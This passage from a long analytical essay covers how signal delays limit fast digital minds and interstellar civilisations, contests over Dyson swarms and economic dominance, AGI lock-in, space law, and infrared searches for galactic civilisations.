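
At a million-fold speed-up, a message takes one subjective year to travel 9.5 million kilometres. The Moon is well within that distance, but Venus, the planet that comes closest to the Earth, is about four times that distance away at its nearest.

### Comparison with human empires

People have governed across long delays before. Around 1800, a letter from London took five or six months to reach Calcutta by sea. Spanish governors in Manila, who received their orders by way of Mexico, could wait two years for a reply from Madrid. These empires lasted for centuries, though the governors had to make many decisions themselves, and governments at home often learned about a war after it had started.

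Minds running 1,000 times faster than people could therefore govern the solar system with delays like those human rulers have coped with. Neptune would be about as remote as Calcutta was from London. At a million-fold speed-up, even an interplanetary state would have the delays that people associate with an interstellar one. Orders reaching a governor on Neptune would seem as old as orders from the mid-sixteenth century seem to people today, and Mars would seem as remote as stars 6 to 42 light-years away seem to people.

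Henson asks how much delay a society can bear before it breaks into smaller units. At a million-fold speed-up, the wait for a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit would be about 63 years according to the formula, not the 2,169 years he gives. He thinks 2,000 years is too long for a single state, but a state might survive waits of 63 years, particularly if its citizens did not age.

Thinking faster does not change how many replies arrive in a calendar year. Even when Mars is furthest away, Earth could exchange messages with it at a rate of nearly 12,000 round trips a year. But much more would happen at both ends between one message and the next. An order that takes 42 subjective years to arrive might come after the government it was meant for has ceased to exist and the problem has been forgotten.

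Vinge thought that a merely fast mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million-fold speed-up, three weeks is about 57,000 subjective years. In that time the mind could receive hundreds of replies from Mars, but it would burn out long before a message reached another star.

### How large a fast mind can be

Signal delay also limits the size of a single mind. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures the problem by comparing the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time the system takes over one basic step:

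S = length ÷ (signal speed × step time)

A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres a second, and a nerve cell takes about a thousandth of a second for each step. A signal therefore crosses the brain in about the time of one step, so S is about 1. When S is much larger, each part of the system completes many steps before signals from the others reach it. Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed, with signals travelling at the speed of light, could extend about 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the width of the Earth, before delays began to slow it down. At a million-fold speed-up, the limit would be 30 metres.

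Henson applies similar reasoning to a community of uploads, human minds copied into computers. If they think a million times faster than people and refuse to wait more than two subjective seconds for a reply, they must all live within 300 metres of one another. He imagines 28 million of them, each in a computer the size of a coffee cup, covering a sphere on the floor of the deep ocean. Cooling them would take more water than the Mississippi carries. Each tenfold increase in speed cuts the possible population by a factor of 100, so a community running 100 million times faster than people could have only 2,800 members.

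Some pressure of this kind already exists in finance, where trading firms pay to put their computers near an exchange's network connections and save a few microseconds. The 300-metre figure assumes that everyone wants to converse with everyone else. People also write letters, and many live well in countries where most of their fellow citizens never speak to them.

Heat is another reason for fast computers to be small. A computer produces heat throughout its volume but can radiate it only from its surface, so a bigger one has more trouble staying cool. In a post on Sandberg's blog, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, the maximum radius for a ball that cools only through its surface is:

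Maximum radius = 3 × 5.67 × 10^-8 × temperature^4 ÷ heat produced per cubic metre

A ball that produced as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain could be only about two kilometres in radius, even with its surface at 3,600 K, which is hot enough to melt most materials. Pumped coolant and large radiators would raise the limit, but they take up room and so lengthen signal delays.

Running more slowly helps much more. In the post's example, a type of computer that can be 470 metres in radius at full speed produces only a thousandth of the heat at 3% of that speed, so it could be 470 kilometres in radius. Its volume would be a billion times larger, so even with each part running more slowly, it would do about 30 million times as much work in total. A civilisation that wanted to do as much thinking as possible would therefore build huge, slow computers rather than the small, fast ones suited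 to quick answers.

Sandberg also sketches a planet-sized computer called Zeus, a diamond-like ball 9,000 kilometres in radius. Nearly all of it would be wiring, even though only one connection in a hundred would go to a distant part of the machine. The processors would form a shell just 1,350 metres thick. Each processor would take tens of billions of steps in the time a signal took to cross the ball.

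Sandberg thinks Zeus could still be one mind. In the human brain, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower ones step in when necessary. A larger mind could have more layers, with the top layer thinking very slowly while lower ones handle urgent matters. The blog post extends the idea to civilisations, which could be "both very large and arbitrarily slow" as a whole even if their individual members were so fast that the outside world seemed frozen to them.

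### The empire-state and the city-state

Milan Ćirković, who defended space settlement against Torres in 2019, had earlier argued in *Against the Empire* (2008) that advanced civilisations would probably stay compact. He contrasts two models. An "empire-state" keeps spreading from star to star and eventually uses the resources of a whole galaxy. A "city-state" lives on the resources of its own planetary system, perhaps with some material from nearby stars, and concentrates on using those resources better. He admits that both models are extremes and that real civilisations would probably combine them.

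Ćirković's main argument is about motives. Evolution explains why people want children and territory, because ancestors who wanted them left more descendants. Machine minds would not pass on genes or compete for mates, and they could copy themselves whenever they liked. He therefore thinks it is inconsistent to explain human expansion by natural selection and then expect minds no longer subject to it to keep expanding.

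He also argues that an empire would be expensive and unnecessary. Travel between the stars will never be cheap unless somebody finds a shortcut through space, and he believes that the Spanish and Portuguese empires cost more than they earned. A civilisation also wouldn't have to move when its star ran out of fuel. Fusion in a star releases less than 1% of the energy in its mass, and matter falling towards a dead star could release at least ten times as much, so a careful civilisation could live on local supplies for a very long time.

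Growth might even make a civilisation work less well, because beyond some size its signals would suffer from delay, limited capacity and noise. Ćirković adds that colonists might destroy alien life, and that a state with forces for conquest might use them against its own citizens. He also notes that city-states have been far more common in history than empires, but calls this his weakest argument. He thinks the absence of visible galactic empires also supports his case.

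Ćirković's city-state would use a whole planetary system, so by Vinge's standards it would still be an interplanetary empire. This makes Ćirković's two positions easier to reconcile, since people would have to settle space before they could build such a city-state. But its size is a problem for his argument about delay. If waiting 480 subjective years for a message from Neptune makes a state unworkable, the city-state would be unworkable too, unless its citizens lived close together or thought more slowly.

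Temperature could give compact civilisations a reason to move. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase about 100 times as many bits at 3 K as at room temperature. In an earlier paper, *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury therefore expect civilisations that care about computing to migrate towards the cold outer parts of the Galaxy, stopping where matter becomes too scarce. This migration would not require an empire, because the civilisation could take everything with it.

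### Smart's inward turn

The futurist John Smart goes much further in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012). He proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into "inner space", meaning smaller, denser and more efficient computers, and end up somewhere like a black hole. He thinks civilisations develop like embryos, with details that vary but main stages that come in a fixed order.

Shrinking would reduce signal delay. Sandberg calculates that a black hole used as a computer would take as long to change one bit as a signal would take to cross it, so its parts would not have to wait for one another. But a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Larger ones last far longer, but nobody knows how to put a question into a black hole or get an answer out.

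The embryo comparison is much weaker than the physics. Biologists know that embryos develop in a regular way because they have watched many of them, but nobody has watched a civilisation reach the later stages. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) repeats that intelligence always heads inward and adds that it becomes more ethical as it grows more complex, while acknowledging that there is little science to prove or disprove such beliefs. Computers have become smaller and denser, but the companies that make them have also built more data centres, so the history of computing supports the idea of outward growth as well as inward.

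### Why the settlements could spread anyway

Signal delay limits a civilisation only if its parts have to work together. Tim Freeman, a reader of Henson's article, agreed that the largest organised community of fast minds might be small, but pointed out that a community can grow without being organised. If each community produces more than one offshoot that also wants to spread, they will eventually fill the universe with what he called "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms". A self-replicating probe can settle a star without orders from home.

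Cost limits expansion, but probably not by much. Spain had to keep paying for fleets and garrisons, whereas whoever launches a self-replicating probe pays only once. Ćirković's argument is stronger when applied to profit, because hardly any cargo would be worth sending back between stars. Whoever launched the probe would need another reason, such as curiosity, safety or a wish for more minds like its own.

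Ćirković is probably right that machine minds need not inherit the human wish for territory, but they could still want more matter and energy, because these would help with almost any other aim, such as proving theorems or creating as many happy minds as possible. Sandberg thinks any competition within a civilisation would give its members a strong incentive to find new resources. He also points out that a civilisation confined to a finite region has a finite number of possible states, so it would eventually have to repeat itself if it lasted forever.

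Greater efficiency does not remove the need for energy either. Cooling a computer from room temperature to 3 K makes it about a hundred times more efficient, but the cold of space allows little further gain. Sandberg compares Zeus, which runs at 4 K, with a swarm of computers around the Sun at 395 K. The swarm uses about 100 times as much energy to erase each bit, but it captures so much sunlight that it can erase tens of trillions of times as many bits.

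A civilisation might stop growing because it decided it had enough. Centauri Dreams raises the question of whether a civilisation must absorb all the energy around it, or would grow only until it reached its own best way of life. Vinn (2026) suggests in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?* that a mind with immortality, perfect memory and unlimited thinking power would not need technology at all. But Vinn assumes these abilities, and any mind that obeys known physics would still need energy to think and to correct its errors. Contentment is a more plausible reason to stop. Human motives are a poor guide to how often it would occur, which fits the weaker version of the foresight claim, that people cannot guess a post-human civilisation's aims.

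The compact model requires nearly everybody to be content to stay at home. Suppose a solar system has 1,000 communities and 999 of them never expand. The other founds a new community around another star, and the number of expanding communities then doubles every 10,000 years. After 100,000 years there are 1,024 of them, so most communities now want to expand, even though nobody has changed their mind.

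For expansion to continue, enough of the offshoots must also want to spread. If each expanding community founds three others and only a quarter of those want to continue, it leaves an average of 0.75 expanding successors, and the expansion eventually dies out. Natural selection could still operate on minds that no longer depend on genes, although Ćirković expects it to lose its importance then, because it needs only copies that resemble their originals and differ in how fast they spread. Software can be copied far more accurately than animals pass their traits to their young, so selection might be stronger among machine minds than among animals.

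Smart's hypothesis has the same problem. He accepts that a few civilisations might resist the inward move, but regards them as developmental failures and expects them to be very rare. They would not stay rare if they multiplied, just as a single cell that escapes the controls on its development and keeps dividing can become a cancer even if the cells around it develop normally.

Ćirković has two replies to would-be empire builders. He cites Parkinson's suggestion that efficient city-states might contain their expanding neighbours. That could work, but the city-states would need forces near other stars, so they would have to expand somewhat themselves. He also describes Robin Hanson's "burning of cosmic commons", in which a front of colonists races outwards and leaves exhausted space behind it. He thinks this outcome is so bad that civilisations would choose another path early on. But a commons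 is usually depleted because each user gains by taking more, even when everybody dislikes the result. Preventing this would require an agreement that binds every faction before the first probe leaves, and such an agreement is easier to reach while they all still live around one star.

Impatience might keep some fast minds at home. At a million-fold speed-up, a 21-year trip to the nearest star would last 21 million subjective years, and a factory that copied itself in a year would seem to take a million years. But one of Henson's readers remarked that Magellan's backers did not sit around for three years waiting for his ship, and fast minds could likewise work on other things or switch themselves off until a probe arrived.

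A civilisation could also choose to think slowly, and the need to save energy would encourage it. In the blog post's example, a computer running at 3% of full speed uses about 3% as much energy for each step. Ćirković's arguments from delay and from efficiency therefore work against each other, because the most efficient minds would be slow and would hardly notice the delays. To a mind running 1,000 times slower than a person's, a message to the nearest star would seem to take about a day and a half. To one running a million times slower, a message across the whole Galaxy would seem to take about five weeks.

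An emperor who thought that slowly could rule the Galaxy only if the subjects thought just as slowly. Anyone who thought at an ordinary human pace could plan and carry out a ten-year revolt in what the emperor would experience as about five minutes.

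## Who would control an expanding civilisation

Messages between stars take years to arrive, so nobody could govern the Galaxy as a president governs a country. An expanding civilisation might still have one ruler if somebody took control before the ships left and found a way to keep it. Otherwise it might contain many powers competing for the same stars, or separate societies that have little to do with one another. Much depends on what happens in the solar system, which is small enough for one power to seize.

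### Three chances to take control

JordanStone thinks a galaxy of independent settlements might destroy itself, but he also fears that one company or country could seize control of everything. He sees three stages at which this could happen. First, somebody could win control of the Earth with the most powerful AI or with self-replicating machines. If nobody did, somebody could take over the solar system by building a Dyson swarm to collect the Sun's energy. If that didn't happen either, somebody could try to reach most of the Galaxy's stars before anyone else. He guesses that about 70% of the long-term future depends on the contest for the Earth, 30% on the contest for the Sun's energy and almost nothing on the race to the stars.

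To explain why the Sun matters more than the stars, he imagines two would-be conquerors. One heads for Alpha Centauri to build a swarm there, while the other builds one around the Sun. At 20% of light speed, the traveller would take 21 years to arrive. If a swarm doubled every seven months, as in the plan to dismantle Mercury, the one around the Sun would double 36 times before the traveller could start building, growing by a factor of about 70 billion. The conqueror at home could also block the laser that pushed the traveller's ship, or the one meant to slow it down.

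### The value of a head start

On any of the estimates here, the owner of just 0.1% of a swarm would have far more power than everyone on Earth combined. JordanStone puts the output of that share at 700 million times the Earth's energy, but this figure does not match a comparison with either humanity's power use or the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so 0.1% of its output is about 19 billion times the power humanity uses, or about six billion times if the collectors turn a third of the light into usable energy. It is only about two million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

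He also calculates that a swarm's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area four years after the builder started. A rival who wanted to draw level at that point would have to start with 80 times as much. If the leader had invested $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion. The general rule is:

Extra investment needed = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every 7.6 months. The table shows how much the result depends on that doubling time.

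| Rival's delay | Doubling every month | Every 7.6 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 64 times | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| One year | 4,100 times | 3 times | 1.4 times |
| Four years | 280 trillion times | 80 times | 4 times |

If both sides invested the same amount and kept doubling every 7.6 months until they had used all the sunlight, a one-year lead would give the leader three-quarters of it, and a four-year lead almost 99%.

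A large country could probably afford $40 billion. At its early 2026 rate, SpaceX alone would spend that much on AI equipment in about 15 months. Making and launching so many collectors at once might be harder than paying for them. But a latecomer could also study the leader's machines and improve on them. If its collectors doubled every 6 months instead of every 7.6 months, it would close an 80-fold lead in about 15 years. By then, a leader that had begun with one square kilometre would still have less than a ten-millionth of a full swarm.

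Secrecy would help the leader. A company could pretend to be mining asteroids, work on the far side of the Sun, or turn its thin collectors edge-on to Earth so that telescopes could hardly see them. JordanStone is only about 20% sure that anyone could hide this work, and even then not for long. Heat would make hiding harder, because a working collector has to radiate away the energy it absorbs.

He also doubts that several powers could share the Sun, since one could build closer in and shade the others. A complete shell at a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun would have about a fifteenth of the area of one at Mercury's distance. But its collectors would reach about 1,050 K, far too hot for ordinary solar cells. The advantage would therefore go to whoever had the most heat-resistant design, which might be a latecomer.

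Some of JordanStone's readers doubted that anyone would get a long head start. One pointed out that machines able to build a swarm could also expand industry on Earth, so everyone who had them would already be racing. Even a year's lead might be decisive, so no serious competitor would allow one. JordanStone replied that a weaker power might give up competing on Earth and devote all its resources to space. That is possible, but its rivals would have good reason to watch for it.

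Another reader thought the technology was far too immature for a secret bid, comparing the gap between today's research and a self-replicating factory in space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. Closing it would take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. In a newsletter article, Epoch AI (2026) also asks for more careful thought about what building a Dyson sphere takes, because people who discuss AI often expect one within a few years of automated AI research. JordanStone expects a full swarm to take 20 to 60 years, but he calls this a subjective opinion and bases it partly on an unpublished model.

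### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, suggested to JordanStone that the contest might end before anyone reached space, because Earth has so much room for growth. Humanity's power use could double about 13 times before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth, although waste heat would become a serious problem well before that.

Davidson explains how one country could win in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. But in an industrial explosion, a bigger economy could build more machine workers and so might grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with the formula:

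Output after t years = Y ÷ (1 − k × Y × t)

Here Y is the starting output and k is a constant. Suppose one country starts with 60 units of output and grows at 6% a year, while everyone else together starts with 40 and grows at 4%. The two sides do not trade or copy each other's technology.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
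| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output about two months later, so it must fail before then. Most of the larger economy's gain comes in the last two years, so that gain would depend on growth becoming extremely fast before it hits physical limits. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years, and that it could plausibly end up doubling in weeks. He notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

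The leader would also need more than half of world output, since otherwise everyone else could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and says a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. That is close to the 73% it would have if the ratio of its output to everyone else's rose eightfold, whereas multiplying its share by eight would give an impossible 200%. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

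Cutting off trade would hurt the leader too, because no country can make everything it needs. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that reduces every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output and could still pull ahead. Its strong position might also let it negotiate a better deal or withdraw from trade gradually.

Davidson worries most that other countries would copy the leader's technology. They could buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own AI on answers from the leader's AI. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If an American system taught German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, Germany would end up with the robots. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales.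 Davidson thinks a group that had seized power in a coup, or an alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries, might do so.

An alliance might be afraid to try leaving others behind, because each partner could be in the next group to lose. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding promises enforced by AI could prevent these further splits, and that a single country's government could forbid them.

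A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought even a small country could win if it was years ahead in an intelligence explosion, and perhaps if it was only months ahead. Once AI did all the research, no human employee would know enough to leak anything important. The reader assumed that nobody would attack the country or impose a very strong trade embargo, which is a strong assumption if its neighbours are frightened. Another participant replied that if improvements in software soon ran out, slower countries could catch up during the many years it would take to build new industry.

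Davidson thinks a single company might outgrow the rest of the world, though he considers this unlikely. If a company had $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion the rest of the world has. But with Binder's central doubling times of four to eight months, it would have only $2 trillion to $5 trillion by then.

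Space resources could make an economic lead permanent. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is better. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, other countries will catch up. But if it has already taken 90% of the solar system's resources, the others will still be left with only 10%. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of those resources.

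### Keeping rivals out of space

A leader could take a larger share by stopping others from leaving Earth. Citing Fin Moorhouse's work, JordanStone lists shutting rivals out of space as one way a first mover could strengthen its position. Rockets are easy targets because they leave from known sites, follow predictable paths and carry huge amounts of fuel. A country with weapons in orbit could destroy them on the way up.

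The blockade would have to stop nearly everything, though. If machinery in space doubled every 7.6 months, destroying half of a rival's cargo would set it back by only 7.6 months. Destroying 99% would set it back by a little over four years, and the surviving 1% would then multiply unless the blockading country destroyed that too. Filling Earth orbit with debris might close it more completely, but to everyone, so only a country that already had self-sufficient industry further out could do this and keep expanding.

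The countries under the blockade would still have armies, and some would have nuclear weapons. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his argument about growth, but it is hard to leave out here because a country that expected to lose access to space forever might well decide to fight while it could.

### Ruling through copies

A ruler that controlled the solar system could extend its rule to other stars by sending a copy of itself with every probe, since orders from home would arrive too late. Each copy would govern its settlement and make the decisions the original would have made with the same information.

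Only a digital mind could control an expanding civilisation for very long. *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could lock in one set of rulers or values, making them practically impossible to change for a very long time. Human rulers die, and later generations reinterpret their laws. A computer could store complicated values exactly, and a copy of the original mind could explain what they were supposed to mean. The paper claims that institutions could become so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt them.

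Copying errors would be fairly easy to control. A computer could keep several copies of the ruler's mind, compare them each day and correct any bit that disagreed with the majority. Suppose a mind takes up 10^15 bits and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in a day. With five copies, a lasting error would require the same bit to change in at least three of them on the same day, and about 37 billion such errors would be expected in ten billion years. The expected number falls to about 0.5 with nine copies and about two in a million with eleven.

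These figures assume that errors occur independently. A fault in the program that compares the versions could corrupt all of them at once, and an explosion could destroy them all. The ruler would need backups in several places and a working industry to keep replacing the hardware, but a civilisation that can settle other stars should be able to provide both.

Changed circumstances are a harder problem, because perfect copies can still disagree about facts. Two identical rulers at different stars might each receive a report that the other had gone mad, and each might prepare for war. Wiping their memories periodically would keep them alike but would also erase everything they had learned. Their shared values might also not cover new cases. A ruler told to protect human beings would eventually have to decide whether people who had merged their minds or replaced their bodies still counted as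 human.

JordanStone suggests that the centre could send out corrections to the system of government, like a software update that spreads at the speed of light. Settlements at different distances from the centre could then follow different laws for thousands of years. A rebel who could forge an update might take over the whole empire without launching a ship. Refusing all updates would prevent this attack, but it would also preserve any mistakes in the original system.

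Ordinary rebels would have little chance if the local copy controlled the factories, robots and weapons. They would do better if they captured a whole star system, because the nearest loyal ruler would not hear of the revolt for years. JordanStone guesses that a defender with a Dyson swarm would need about a fifth as much energy as an attacker from another star. If so, a rebel system could hold off nearly five loyal ones of the same size. An empire of thousands of systems could still crush it, and identical rulers would probably find it easier than human allies to agree on an attack. But if the rebels had beaten their ruler by finding a flaw in its mind, they could broadcast that flaw, which every other copy would share.

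This would be an empire in that a single ruler's will would govern everywhere, but it would collect no taxes and issue few orders. Its unity would depend almost entirely on what the ruler put into the first probes and on those probes arriving before anyone else's.

### Competition at the frontier

If nobody controls the first launches, the settlers who spread fastest will reach new stars first, whatever they want. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) used this to predict how colonists would behave without knowing their aims. He modelled "seeds" that land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources and launch more seeds. He assumed that colonists vary in what they value, that no central authority controls them and that whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it. After enough generations, the colonists who can travel fastest on average will dominate the leading edge of the expansion.

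The number of new colonies that each colony founds at the leading edge is:

New colonies = resources ÷ (cost of a seed × seeds launched for each one that survives)

Colonists at the edge choose when to launch seeds, how far to send them, and how fast and tough to make them. They get the highest average speed they can while keeping the number of new colonies per existing colony at one or more. Hanson finds that at a stable leading edge this number is exactly one, because if it were higher, some colonists could launch fewer seeds, leave earlier and pull ahead.

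For example, suppose a colony starts with one seed's worth of resources and doubles them every year, and one seed in 1,000 survives a 20-year flight to a star ten light-years away. After ten years the colony can launch about 1,000 seeds and expect one new colony. If it waits 15 years, it can expect about 33. But colonists who launch after ten years take 30 years for each step instead of 35, so they reach stars 1,000 light-years away 500 years earlier.

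Hanson shows that if the risk of destruction is the same for every kilometre, making a seed twice as tough raises its odds of survival from one in a trillion to one in a million. Colonists would therefore give up a great deal for better shielding. They would also use up the resources that let them grow quickly and leave behind those that take longer to exploit. Those who fell behind would hurry to catch up. An expanding civilisation might then have no government and few people at the frontier who cared about what they had built.

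Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that this outcome depends on how strongly people's descendants coordinate during a crucial period. A single ruler who sent loyal copies everywhere would prevent the variation that selection needs. Sending probes directly from the solar system to distant destinations would also leave fewer generations for selection to work on.

Even if nobody coordinated, settlers who wanted to create good lives might not fall far behind. In the example above, a colony that used 1% of its resources to make its members happy would need only about five more days to launch the same number of seeds. Over 100 steps, that adds about a year and a half to a journey of 3,000 years. Using half of its resources would delay each step by a year, so it would reach stars 1,000 light-years away a century late. Selection would favour less generous colonies at the frontier,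 but a colony could also spread quickly first and devote its resources to good lives afterwards. However, its descendants might forget that plan or not want to carry it out.

Hanson also finds that, with a constant risk per kilometre, frontier colonists would wait for local growth to slow before launching. If the earliest settlers did the same, they would not leave the solar system in earnest until its economy had stopped accelerating. This supports JordanStone's view that the contest for the Sun comes before the race to the stars. It also counts against the strong version of Vinge's foresight claim, because competition could make some behaviour predictable even among unpredictable minds.

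### What space law allows

The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. It forbids countries to claim any part of outer space, whether by declaring sovereignty, using it or occupying it. Every country may explore and use space, and governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do there. The treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but not all weapons.

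The treaty does not say clearly whether someone may take material from an asteroid and keep it. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own and sell space resources they obtain, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for exploring space, state that extracting resources does not inherently count as national appropriation. The accords are not a treaty, and neither Russia nor China has signed them. The Moon Agreement of 1979, which very few countries have joined, treats the resources of the Moon and other bodies in the solar system as the common heritage of mankind and calls for an international system to manage them.

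Few people objected when Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned asteroid samples to Earth. The samples weighed only about 5 grams and 120 grams, so the missions are weak precedents for consuming a whole asteroid, let alone a planet.

JordanStone says it is currently legal to seize power by building a Dyson swarm, because mining asteroids, building collectors and gathering sunlight all have legal precedents. He is probably right about the first few collectors. A swarm that left no sunlight for anyone else would be much harder to justify legally, since the Outer Space Treaty gives every country the right to use space and requires each to pay due regard to the others' interests. No court has decided such a case or could force the owner of a swarm to obey its ruling.

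A country can also leave the treaty a year after giving notice. Other countries would have that year to prepare if they started building when the notice arrived. If they waited until the year was over, a doubling time of 7.6 months would leave them behind by a factor of three.

### Proposals for governing expansion

Most of the useful work would have to happen before anyone had a large lead. JordanStone wants countries to make the rules for asteroid mining, space-based solar power and self-replicating machines more inclusive and cautious, because whoever builds a Dyson swarm will inherit those rules. He also argues that early control of launch sites, asteroids and places near the lunar poles could continue after AGI arrives. But he doubts that people will manage a long reflection, a period in which they decide what is worth doing before they spread to other stars.

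Governments could also divide up space resources in advance, for example by gradually giving everyone on Earth tradeable rights to them. People could then share in the wealth of the solar system even if machines had taken their jobs. But the rights would be worth little unless somebody enforced them, and a few rich buyers might end up with most of them.

JordanStone lists several ways to expand to other stars without creating either a central tyranny or a galaxy of uncontrolled rivals. Probes could bring material back to the solar system, which would make government much easier because there would be no distant settlements to govern, but transport would waste enormous amounts of energy. Alternatively, a machine much less capable than a superintelligence could go to each star and carry out one fixed plan for a digital society, although it might not cope with anything the planners had missed.

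Another possibility is to start every settlement with the same safeguards against catastrophe and extreme suffering, and leave it free in everything else. This would allow more variety than identical rulers, but somebody would still have to choose the safeguards and make sure no one left without them. Neighbouring systems could also watch one another and raise the alarm, but an alarm from 100 light-years away would take a century to arrive, and help would take at least another century to get there.

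## What the absence of visible galactic civilisations shows

If a civilisation can spread through the Galaxy in the ways described so far, some other species could have done it before humans existed. Astronomers have found no sign that any did. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between reasons to expect visible alien civilisations and the failure to see any. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was.

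The Galaxy holds about 250 billion stars, so even if only one in a billion had produced an intelligent species, there would have been about 250 such species. They would also have had time to travel. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that fairly slow ships could settle the Galaxy's disc in 50 million to a billion years, and the Galaxy is about ten billion years old.

Robin Hanson gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever stops dead matter from turning into a visible, spreading civilisation. If the filter comes early, perhaps because life hardly ever begins, humans have already passed it. If it comes late, after a species has learned to build radios and rockets, it is still ahead of us, and the absence of visible civilisations is a bad sign. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that there may be no single barrier, only the odds of surviving in a generally dangerous universe. A civilisation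 with a 1% chance of dying out each century would have about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 100,000 years. This calculation assumes that the risk stays at 1% even after the civilisation has settled other worlds.

### How many galaxies could have reached us

The absence of visible civilisations is harder to explain if travel between galaxies takes few resources. Armstrong and Sandberg argued that a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could easily send probes to every galaxy within reach. They then reversed the calculation to count the galaxies from which a civilisation could have reached us by now.

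| When the probes left | At 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 263,000 | 1.0 million | 1.9 million |
| 2 billion years ago | 2.6 million | 9.6 million | 16.7 million |
| 5 billion years ago | 77 million | 245 million | 388 million |

Doubling the head start doubles the distance, which multiplies the volume of space by eight. The galaxy counts grow slightly faster because galaxies used to be closer together. A head start of two billion years is plausible, since about three-quarters of the stars in our Galaxy that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun.

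Suppose each of those 2.6 million galaxies had produced just one technical civilisation by two billion years ago. If each civilisation had about a one in 3.7 million chance of sending probes here at half the speed of light, there would be an even chance that none did. Any explanation based on civilisations failing or staying at home must therefore apply to almost all of them.

If the dust between galaxies is thick enough to stop most probes, most of the millions of galaxies in the table no longer count, but the absence of visible civilisations among our own Galaxy's 250 billion stars still needs explaining.

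### Searches for waste heat

A civilisation might be visible even if it never came here. If it used a large share of its galaxy's starlight, it would have to release that energy as heat. Starlight collectors at a few hundred kelvin glow in the infrared, so the galaxy would look too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared. However, ordinary dust has much the same effect.

Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) surveyed about 100,000 galaxies with NASA's WISE infrared telescope in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*. The only earlier published search had covered 163. They looked at whole galaxies because a spacefaring species should fill its galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's life, so most galaxies should be either empty or full. They modelled each galaxy as old stars plus alien heat, with no dust. This exaggerates the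 alien heat, so their figures for it are upper limits.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set stricter limits on a smaller sample. They treated all the light at two infrared wavelengths as possible waste heat and calculated how much each galaxy could be hiding. When a search of N galaxies finds nothing, the usual 95% limit is:

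Largest likely share of galaxies with such a civilisation = 3 ÷ N

For the 19,617 galaxies searched, the upper limit on the share with a visible galactic civilisation is about one in 6,500. If the true share were that high, the chance of finding none would be about 5%. The search excluded galaxies whose colours suggested a burst of star formation or a feeding black hole, although a real galactic civilisation might have the same colours. Including those galaxies hardly changed the limits.

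Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that this method can only set an upper limit on the heat and can never identify a candidate. They modelled the stars, dust and black holes of 129 galaxies individually, using 24 wavelength bands from the ultraviolet to the infrared. A swarm must remove as much energy from the starlight as it adds in heat, and dust also reddens the light of glowing gas, so a full model can distinguish swarms from dust better than colour alone can. They tested this approach in 1,419 trials on data with artificial swarms of different sizes added.

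The table compares these searches with two others. Brian Lacki's 2016 search, as Curtis and colleagues describe it, looked for galaxies enclosed so completely that they would be barely warmer than empty space. Project Hephaistos looked for swarms around single stars.

| Search | Sample | What it could detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | About 100,000 galaxies | More than 85% of starlight turned into heat | None, though 50 galaxies could be above 50% |
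| Lacki | About 3 million galaxies | A whole galaxy enclosed and very cold | None |
| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 galaxies | 21% of the starlight of a galaxy like ours, at 300 K | At most one galaxy in 6,200 |
| Curtis and colleagues | 129 galaxies | 4% to 5% of starlight, in galaxies with little star formation | None |
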